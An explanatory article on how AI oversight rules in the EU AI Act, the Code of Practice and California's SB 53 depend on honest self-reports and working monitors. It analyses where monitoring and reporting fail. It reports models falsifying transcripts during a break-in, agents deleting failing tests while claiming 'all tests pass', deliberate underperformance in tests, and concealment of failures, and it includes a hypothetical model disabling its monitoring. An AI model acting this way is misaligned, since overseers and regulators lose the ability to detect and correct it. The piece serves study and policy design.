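# Human oversight of AI: rules that rely on honest reports and working monitors

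## What human oversight of AI involves and what it takes on trust

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people supervise an AI system to notice its failures and act on them. For example, a senior radiologist might audit the warnings of a scan-reading program, or an engineer might check the changes made to a company's software by an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little help). The European Union's AI Act requires this supervision for high-risk systems, and the companies that build the most capable models describe it in their published safety policies.

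*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation chooses, trains and assigns people to monitor a system and intervene when rules or professional judgment call for it. Their oversight works if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself produce better outcomes. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025 research seminar, says an overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Access to the facts is the hardest of these to secure, because overseers rarely see an AI system's conduct directly and rely instead on logs, alerts, summaries and other people's reports.

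### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish "oversight" from "control", which many writers use as synonyms, by timing and purpose. Control operates before or during use to prevent failures. Examples are a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) that keeps an agent off the internet and a rule that a person must approve each command. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and management. It aims to detect failures, repair the damage and give the organisation reasons to prevent further failures.

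Whether something counts as oversight or control depends on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated factory line with human quality inspectors at its end. The inspectors oversee the system if it is only the machinery, but they are part of its control if it is the whole plant, since they keep faulty goods from leaving. Some oversight is also meant to trigger control, as when an alarm prompts an operator to halt a machine. Gaube and colleagues and the AI Act both count the power to halt or correct a system as part of oversight, and this wider sense is the useful one for reading rules.

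Unlike a sound sandbox, which confines an agent even when nobody is watching, oversight achieves nothing until somebody learns that something has gone wrong. Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures indispensable to all oversight.

### Before, during and after use

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides oversight by when it happens. People audit a model before its release, monitor it while it is in use, and investigate after an incident.

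In an audit before release, testers run the model on prepared tasks and infer how it will behave on real ones. That inference is weaker if the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it, which UK AISI lists among the pressures already visible. Monitoring during use covers real behaviour but has to keep pace with it, and many people do not attempt this. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents at work and relied mostly on reviewing the finished output. Investigators have more time, but they can only work from the logs that somebody kept. The AI Act's oversight duty applies only during use, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at the seminar that Langer and colleagues record.

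Evidence from all these stages can go into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Manheim and Homewood want developers to argue in a safety case or similar document why their oversight is sufficient for a given risk, because merely having a person "in the loop" does not show that it is. A developer might argue, for example, that its tests found no sabotage and that its monitoring will catch whatever the tests missed. That argument holds only while both claims are true. *Loss of Oversight*, the full AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless developers act. In a summary of the study, Taylor and the other AISI researchers ask developers to project whether those foundations will last, so that safety arguments "do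 not silently expire".

### The path of information

A fictional company runs a coding agent for 10,000 sessions a week. In each session the agent receives a task, such as fixing a bug in the payment software, then edits files, runs tests and writes a short summary. An AI monitor inspects the sessions and raises alerts. A small review team reads the alerts and some of the summaries, and the company reports on the agent's safety to a regulator and the public. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, reconstructed from developers' public documents, with logging, automated flags, filters, summaries, and human audit of a minority of cases.

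The path starts with what the agent does and what it writes about those actions. Its closing summary is a self-report, meaning anything a model states about its own actions, results or reasons. Many models also produce a chain of thought, the step-by-step text they write before answering or acting. Anyone who accepts the summary trusts that it matches the session, and anyone who reads the chain of thought trusts that it bears on what the model then does. Under the rule for reviewers in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an explanation counts as evidence only if it makes a check possible, such as a test someone can rerun.

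Next, a log stores the session and a monitor checks it. A monitor is a tool, often itself an AI model, that inspects a system's actions or reasoning and raises alerts. People trust that the log is complete and accurate, and that the monitor ran at all. But logs can be incomplete or contain false records. In July 2026, during internal testing, models belonging to the developer OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because computing environments had reset or runs had ended early. Falsified records affected roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

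The human reviewer, whose job is to watch the system and step in, seldom reads a whole session. Filters discard alerts that look minor, and another model often summarises the rest. Even an attentive reviewer therefore has to trust that the filters dropped nothing serious and that the summary kept what mattered. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its own monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note that it has also acknowledged occasionally changing its filters without measuring whether they miss more real cases.

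The company then turns the team's findings into a report. The regulator cannot see the sessions and trusts that the company looked, counted correctly and disclosed what it found. Manheim and Homewood doubt that firms will always do so, because firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to search hard for them. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks and the relevant law and found a good deal about technical safeguards, such as sandboxes and access limits, but much less about who is responsible for what. They found no named person or body responsible for duties such as incident reporting and the assessment of catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that such people may well exist inside the companies, but an outsider has no way to tell.

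The report finally reaches an authority, a customer or a citizen, who relies on it and on every unchecked step before it. The developer, which builds the model or system and which the AI Act calls the "provider", is often a different organisation from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Each then depends on what the other passes on.

### The two assumptions

Most of what people take on trust when overseeing AI falls under two assumptions. One is the honest-reporting assumption, that models and developers tell overseers the truth, and enough of it. It covers what models report about themselves and what developers tell authorities, customers and the public. It can fail for either group through lies, omissions or honest mistakes.

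Suppose the agent's summary reads "all tests pass". If the session's test output showed two failures, the summary is false. If the tests pass only because the agent deleted the two that had failed, the summary omits that important fact. If the agent tested the wrong version of the code and nothing in the session revealed this, the summary is an honest mistake. A reviewer can distinguish these cases by comparing the summary with the information in the session, without settling whether a model can lie in the human sense.

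A company's statements can fail in the same ways. Its managers may claim that the monitor covers every session while knowing that one team is exempt, publish the number of alerts but leave out the one that led to an incident, or repeat in good faith a figure that an engineer got wrong. Outsiders often struggle to tell which has happened. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues argue that high coverage in one category of activity can leave an important gap elsewhere, though they do not call the figure false. A regulator who took the figure to describe all activity would have drawn the wrong conclusion even if nobody had lied.

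The working-monitor assumption is that monitors see the relevant activity, recognise violations and alert someone in time, and that this person has the power to act. A warning is useful only if all four conditions hold.

- *Coverage.* The monitor has to receive the activity in question. A METR employee who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 found that it missed altogether the calls that agents made to subordinate agents, as Charnock and colleagues recount.
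- *Recognition.* The monitor has to tell a violation from ordinary work, and how well it does so depends on what it can read. METR measured an average catch rate of 52% for monitors without access to an agent's reasoning and 80% for monitors with it.
- *Timeliness.* Many monitors examine a session only after the agent has acted. Carlucci and colleagues single out a 30-minute delay in the published arrangements and ask how it compares with the speed at which an agent makes changes. Half an hour is short for a slow drift in code quality and far too long for a deleted database.
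- *Delivery.* The alert has to reach a person who can stop the agent or undo its work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes this a condition of deployment: where nobody can name the owner of a decision, escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict. An analyst who sees the alert but lacks the permissions to halt the agent does not meet the condition either.

Manheim and Homewood propose a similar rough measure, the product of the coverage, detection and remediation rates. If any one rate is near zero, so is the product, however high the others are.

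### When a report and a monitor fail together

In one of the invented company's 10,000 sessions, the agent deletes two failing tests from the payment software instead of fixing the bug. The review team relies on the agent's summary and the monitor to learn what happened.

| The agent's summary | The monitor | What the review team has |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the deletion | Raises an alert | Two records that agree |
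| "All tests pass" | Raises an alert | An alert that contradicts the summary |
| Mentions the deletion | Raises no alert | An open admission, if someone reads that summary |
| "All tests pass" | Raises no alert | Nothing that marks this session out from the other 9,999 |

The team can test the wrong statements in a misleading summary. But when a monitor fails, the team sees no alerts, just as they would in a week without problems. If only the summary or only the monitor fails, the other still gives the team a reason to open the log.

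When both fail, that reason disappears. The log may well contain the deletion, but with 10,000 sessions a week, people will find it only by luck or a deliberate search. The team counts no incidents, so the company, in good faith, wrongly reports none. The regulator then takes the clean record as evidence that the agent is safe and may allow it more freedom. A lack of reports has already misled a developer. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models during its own security testing, and Charnock and colleagues note that the break-ins initially went undetected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sampling sessions that the monitor did not flag as well as those it did, which gives the lost session some chance of being found.

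The report and the monitor are unlikely to fail together only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If the company saves money by having its monitor read the agent's summaries instead of checking what the agent did, one false sentence defeats both safeguards. It is still an open research question which monitoring methods share weaknesses in this way, and Taylor includes it in a personal list of the questions most worth studying.

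## Reading the rules for what they assume

Laws and codes depend on a model's reports being true and on monitors working, but they seldom say so. The assumption is implied by ordinary phrases such as "becomes aware", "reason to consider" and "to the best of their knowledge". A reader can find it by asking of each clause who supplies the information, who can check it, what starts the duty, and what happens if the information is false.

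### The four questions

Finding who supplies the information in a report means tracing it past the party that signs the report to the earliest record of the event. That record may be a log that the AI system can alter, and anything based on it is no more reliable than the record itself.

People can check the information only if they have another record of the same event or the power to demand one. An authority that receives a summary, for example, can check it, at least in principle, if it may also demand the logs, but otherwise it can only decide whether to believe the summary.

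The words that trigger a duty deserve the closest reading. Some duties start on a calendar date, or before a deliberate step such as putting a model on the market. Others start when somebody discovers, identifies, suspects or becomes aware of something, so they have no effect until detection succeeds.

The next step is to assume that the information is false and read the rest of the rule to see what would happen. It helps to consider both a company that lies and an honest company whose monitor failed to report a problem. Many rules penalize lying but don't address the monitor's failure.

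A rule might read, "The operator shall notify the authority within seven days of detecting an unauthorised action by the system." The authority has no logs, so it cannot check what the operator reports, and the operator relies on a monitor to detect the action. Because the duty starts at detection, an operator whose monitor misses the action never has to notify anyone. A better draft would require a report at the end of every month, listing the unauthorised actions found, the share of activity the monitor covered and the result of the monitor's latest test. The operator would then have to report even when the monitor found nothing, and someone could question that report.

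### The EU AI Act: dates and older systems

The AI Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, and most of these duties do not apply yet. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Annex I covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of Articles 12, 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. For Annex I products, which already had a later date, the start is now 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late.

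If a vendor sold the first unit of a system before the relevant date, the duties apply to that system only after its design changes significantly, and the vendor may keep selling identical units in the meantime. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Someone judging a system's oversight in 2029 therefore has to find out when its first unit went on sale before deciding whether Article 14 applies.

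The Omnibus left Article 73, on incident reporting, unchanged, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. On a plain reading, Article 73 already applies, though it covers almost no systems yet.

### Article 14 and the stop button

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and override it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

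Article 14(4)(e) adds the power to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A person has to notice a problem before pressing the button, and the clause doesn't ensure that they will. What they can notice depends on the system's output, the interface and the provider's account of how the system fails. If a wrong output looks normal, nobody presses the button, even though the provider and deployer may both have complied in full. Studies of reviewers are needed to establish whether they can notice what Article 14 expects them to.

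Logs give the overseer a second record of events. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, follow the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The provider decides in advance which events are relevant to those purposes. Neither of these paragraphs of Article 12 sets a test of completeness or requires protection against alteration by the system itself. Investigators found both missing and falsified records after the Hugging Face break-in, so the claim that a system keeps logs still needs checking.

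### The deployer's duties and the incident clock

Most of the daily work falls to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If those instructions omit a way the system can fail, a deployer who follows them can comply with the clause and still miss the failure.

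Article 26(5) sets different triggers for two duties. A deployer with reason to consider that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and must suspend use. The duty to immediately report a serious incident starts only once the deployer has "identified" one. A cautious deployer will act on suspicion rather than wait for proof that harm has occurred.

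Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That minimum can be too short for a failure that nobody notices at first. If a deployer discovers in month eight that a system has misidentified people since month one, the deployer may have already lawfully deleted the first two months of logs.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link with the AI system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or for one specified class of serious incident. The first report may be incomplete. These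 periods all run from awareness of the incident, so they never begin if no monitor, employee or victim brings it to light.

Article 73 does protect the evidence once a report exists, because the provider may not then alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause without first telling the authorities. The law also required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September 2025, eight weeks after the deadline (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

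### Are two people two checks?

Article 14(5) contains the AI Act's most specific oversight rule. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a station camera to a name on a list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Union or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

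The rule is appealing because a second examiner can catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose each examiner wrongly accepts 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same false match in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1), so the second examiner removes nine in ten of the first one's errors.

Suppose instead that 8% of false matches are such close lookalikes that anyone comparing the two pictures accepts them, and that only the rest of each examiner's mistakes are unrelated. Each examiner alone still accepts 10% of false matches. Both accept all of the lookalikes and a tiny share of the others, about 8% in total, so hiring the second examiner lowers the rate from 10% to 8%. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any shared source of error, such as a poor camera image,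 a misleading similarity score or a database entry under the wrong name.

Two people who read the same output can therefore catch each other's careless mistakes, but they are little better than one person at catching the system's errors. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) supports keeping the first examiner's verdict from the second. The article does not require the second examiner to see different evidence, though a deployer may arrange this. One examiner could compare the images without seeing the system's score while the other looks for independent facts, such as a travel record that places the person in another city.

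The logs give an inspector limited help in finding out which arrangement a deployer used. According to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they record when the system was in use, the database it searched, the data that matched and who verified the result. Two names in a log show that two people confirmed the match, but not what each of them looked at.

### What the EU does about false information

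Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of most duties. *Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information "in reply to a request". This covers honest errors as well as lies, so it is stricter than the California rule below. But it applies only to replies, so someone at the authority has to know enough to ask.

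The Omnibus gives similar powers to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the most general models and certain systems built on them. When a company under investigation offers commitments, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company's information turns out to have been incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Its power to impose fines on these systems lapses after five years, counted from the day of the infringement or, for a continuing one, from the day it ends. A company's duty to report an incident begins only when the incident is discovered, but the five years run even if nobody has detected the infringement. A company may therefore avoid a fine for a false answer if nobody detects it in that time.

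### The Code of Practice: rules that partly expect failure

In July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It is for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that only the most capable models can cause. Companies choose whether to sign, and the drafters note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The legal duties behind the Code are binding, and *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives their start date as 2 August 2025.

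Several clauses, most clearly Measure 3.5, assume that a developer's safeguards or judgments may be wrong. Once a model is on the market, the developer must give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its chains of thought where available, and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. "Independent" excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially or operationally. The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission, since a test no longer gives a fair result once a model has trained on it.

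Evaluators may also publish their findings. The developer may not retaliate, legally or technically, against those who keep to certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and not misusing personal data. It cannot hold back publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These rules let evaluators act as a check that does not depend on the developer being candid about results.

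Measure 3.5, however, depends on the developer's honesty about access. The developer sets the selection criteria and supplies the model. It also judges whether the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and if so, it owes evaluators no access under this measure. The access covers the model but not the logs of its work inside the company. The measure begins when a model goes on the market, so it gives outsiders no right to examine a model that so far only the developer's own staff use.

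Under Measure 4.1, a developer deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable has to add a safety margin for mistakes in its own assessments and for safeguards that fail, for example because they are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Few rules on AI are this explicit that a safeguard can stop working without its owner's consent. But the margin need only be "appropriate", and the developer decides what that means, so the calculation behind it is worth checking. If a developer assumes its monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts, it should also work out whether the risk would still be acceptable if the monitor caught only 50% or were turned off.

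Under Measure 7.2, the developer's Model Report to the AI Office must include a detailed justification for releasing the model and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This addresses the AISI researchers' worry that safety arguments may expire without anyone noticing. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a near miss or the occurrence of one of the listed conditions. Even without such grounds, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

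The list is more useful when the developer writes entries that a person can check. "This justification lapses if our monitoring becomes ineffective" is true but nearly worthless, because an ineffective monitor doesn't alert anyone that it has stopped working. A better entry would be "This justification lapses if the monitor misses more than two of the 20 planted violations in its monthly test", which a person can check on a known date. Measure 7.5 includes another observable sign, a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. The report to the AI Office should mention this change when it affects how well the safeguards work.

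The AI Office can check some of this itself. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office may ask for many more. An official can then compare the developer's description with the model's behaviour. However, the developer draws the samples, and five can easily miss a rare fault. If 1% of test runs go wrong, five random runs will all look fine about 95% of the time.

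If a developer finds a model's risks unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, and to assess the model again before going ahead.

#### Incident reports under Commitment 9

The Code's incident rules build on a binding duty in Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Commitment 9 sets deadlines for these reports. A first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within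 60 days of resolving it.

These deadlines also run from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, but a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to bring an incident under the rule. The drafters also made awareness more likely. Samwald and colleagues observe that information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident, so they require record-keeping before anything happens. Measure 9.1 directs developers to police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and has them tell users and other companies how to report problems. Developers may then still learn of an incident if their internal monitor fails. The final report has to cover root causes, including any failure of the safeguards.

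The Code's definition of deception covers model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, such as when a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. The definition also helps here because an investigator can apply it without establishing what the model intended.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025. The duties discussed here applied from 1 January 2026, the default under California law, because the act sets no start date for them. The act covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties, including publishing a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of one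 incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, includes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duties to report incidents and not to mislead about catastrophic risk, but this penalty applies only to large developers.

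Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is valuable because a company often uses a model internally before anyone outside can test it. The summaries are due every three months, but a developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it notifies the Office in writing. The Office receives only the summary, which the act exempts from public records requests, so an outside researcher cannot compare what a company told the state with what it told the public. When a developer redacts a document that it has to publish, however, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can compare the two versions.

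Employees are the act's best check on a developer that knows the truth and conceals it, though this check fails if the employees have been misled too. A frontier developer may not prevent or punish disclosures by staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may make these disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to the employer's action against them, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it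 would have acted anyway.

### A duty that waits for discovery

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident can occur when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", even if nobody has been injured. The deception must take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit false log entries, so on a plain reading, a model that falsified its logs during such a test could still fall within the category.

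A frontier developer has to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering it. But the incident is itself a successful deception of the people or tools that would discover it. The better the deception works, the later these deadlines fall, and if no one discovers it, the developer never has to report it.

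In a hypothetical case, a model at a large developer disables part of its monitoring on 1 March and writes false entries to cover the gap. The monitor raises no alert. On 31 March the developer tells the state in its quarterly summary that it has found no attempts to evade oversight. On 10 June an engineer investigating an unrelated storage fault finds the entries and realises they are false. The incident report is due on 25 June, so the developer can meet its deadline by reporting 116 days after the event. Without the storage fault, the state might have received a series of reassuring summaries and no incident report.

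The developer's statement of 31 March, "We have found no attempts", was true. If it had said "There were no attempts", the statement would have been false but might still have been lawful, provided the developer reasonably believed it. A model can therefore cause a false statement to enter a regulator's files without anyone at the company breaking the law.

An exception of this kind is hard to avoid. Without it, a developer that investigated carefully and made a mistake would face the same penalty as one that lied, and companies would publish as little as they could. The statement must be reasonable as well as made in good faith, but the act does not define what counts as reasonable. A developer that never tested its monitor has weak grounds for claiming that the monitor would have caught a problem. If the Attorney General took that view, companies would have a reason to test their monitors.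 But if an honest belief were enough in practice, they could benefit from not knowing how well their monitors work.

The word "discovering" is also open to argument. A developer might date discovery from when an analyst opens the first strange log, or only from when its lawyers agree that the conduct was deceptive and materially increased catastrophic risk. The second reading could delay a report by weeks. The European Code leaves less room for argument because a reasonably likely causal link is enough. An overseer can reduce the ambiguity in California's rule by asking a developer to state in writing who declares an incident, on what evidence, and how soon after the first alert.

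SB 53 has some partial remedies. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. A developer's framework must describe how it identifies such incidents and how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the $1 million penalty. If it promises in the framework to test the monitor every month with planted violations and then skips a test, the Attorney General can pursue the breach without showing that any model deceived anyone. However, the developer writes the framework and may promise something vaguer.

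### Other measures

New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 need the same reading, from the current official text, because bills change between versions and may never become law. The first thing to find in each is the verb that triggers any duty to report. The second is whether anyone outside the company may see more than the company chooses to send. A right to appoint an auditor adds little if the auditor works from the company's summaries.

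The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A signatory that reports falsely breaks a promise but faces no legal penalty under the accord, though general laws against deception may still apply.

### The clauses compared

The last column supposes that the information is false and that nobody has noticed yet.

| Rule and start date | Who supplies the information | Who can check it | What starts the duty | If the information is false |
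|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, stop function: 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | The system's output and the provider's explanations | An overseer with logs or another source | A person notices a problem | Nobody presses the button |
| Article 14(5), two-person check: 2 December 2027 | The identification system | Two examiners, often from the same output | The deployer wants to act on a match | Both examiners may confirm it |
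| Article 12, logs: as Article 14 | The system, for events the provider selected | Deployers and investigators | The system operates | Later checks start from a bad record |
| Article 26, deployers: as Article 14 | The provider's instructions and the deployer's own monitoring | The deployer, the provider and the authority | Reason to consider a risk, or an identified incident | The deployer keeps using the system |
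| Article 73, incidents: 2 August 2026, though classification as high-risk starts later | The provider, often through the deployer | The national authority | Awareness of the incident | No report; a fine is possible for a false reply to a request |
| Code, Measure 3.5: binding duties behind the Code since 2 August 2025 | The developer supplies the model, evaluators the findings | Evaluators, and readers once they publish | The model goes on the market | Evaluators may find and publish the truth |
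| Code, Measures 4.1 and 7.2: as above | The developer | The AI Office, with test samples | Release, then reasonable grounds for doubt or six months | The safety margin may absorb the error |
| Code, Commitment 9: as above | The developer, with press, police and user reports | The AI Office | Awareness of the model's involvement, with a suspected link enough | Outside sources may reveal it |
| SB 53, ban on false statements: 1 January 2026 | The developer | The Attorney General, helped by employees | The developer makes a statement | Up to $1 million for large developers, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable |
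| SB 53, internal-use summaries: 1 January 2026 | The large developer | The Office of Emergency Services, from the summary alone | Three months pass, or the developer's own interval | The state relies on it |
| SB 53, employee protections: 1 January 2026 | Staff who manage incident risk | The Attorney General, federal authorities and managers | An employee has reasonable cause to speak | No disclosure if staff are misled too |
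| SB 53, incident reports: 1 January 2026 | The developer or a member of the public | The Office of Emergency Services | Discovery | No discovery, so no report |

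## Checking what a model says about its own work

Many of the records these rules depend on begin with a model's self-report, such as a coding agent's summary of a finished task or its answer to a question about what it did. In 2025 and 2026, researchers who compared such reports with session records often found the reports false, especially about work the agent had not finished.

### Error, unsupported confidence and deception

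An agent that writes "All tests pass" without good grounds may have made an honest error, such as testing the wrong copy of the code, or it may be hiding failures it saw. It may also have never run the tests and had no evidence either way, though its claim could still be true.

A reviewer can usually tell unsupported confidence, error and deception apart by checking what the agent's tools had returned before it said the tests passed. If the session contains no test run, the claim was unsupported. A passing result from the wrong copy of the code points to an error. A failing result with no later repair points to deception, although the agent may have misread a long output. The agent's working notes may show which it was. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that is hard to call an honest mistake, in which an agent looked for the dose of a drug,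 logged "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

None of this shows that a model intends to deceive. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), leaves intent out of its definition. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver's belief differs from the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. A reviewer would still have to work out what a model "believes" and what benefits it.

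*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) uses a test that is easier to apply because a reviewer needs only the transcript. An agent "overclaims" if its final response claims an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. The test catches an agent that says it read a file it never opened, but not one that tested the wrong copy of the code by mistake.

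### How training can reward a false report

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. A grader that sees only the final answer will give a convincing false report the same score as a true one.

Suppose an agent has failed a hard task. In this invented example, an honest admission earns 0.2 points, while a false report of success earns one point if the grader believes it and nothing if the grader catches it. If the grader catches one false report in ten, a false report earns 0.9 points on average. False reports score higher than honest admissions until the grader catches 80% of them. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the agent can learn to make false reports without planning to.

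There is some evidence that this happens. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing the raters without a matching gain in correctness. They also note that OpenAI's model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

They also suggest a second explanation. If the training tasks are easy enough that an agent always does the work it reports, training never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference appears only later, when a task is long or tedious and claiming to have done it takes much less effort than doing it. A grader that reads the whole session would help if the first explanation is right, but the second also requires training tasks on which agents are likely to fall short. Smyth and colleagues did not test either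 explanation.

### Agents that conceal failure

Guo and colleagues use the term "agentic upward deception" for an agent that meets an obstacle, conceals its failure and does things nobody requested without reporting them. The name comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. In their notation, *g* is the user's goal, *τ* is the full record of the session and *R* is the final report. A function *Φ* returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

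*Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)*

This can hold only if the report describes a success and the session failed. As written, the formula also covers an agent that didn't know it had failed, so "deception" is too strong a word for what it defines.

The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and put an ordinary obstacle in each. The users' instructions did not encourage the models to lie.

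| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | The agent answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | The agent answers without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one lies beside it | The agent uses the other file and does not report it | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
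| The agent has no download tool | The agent does not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The requested file does not exist | The agent does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

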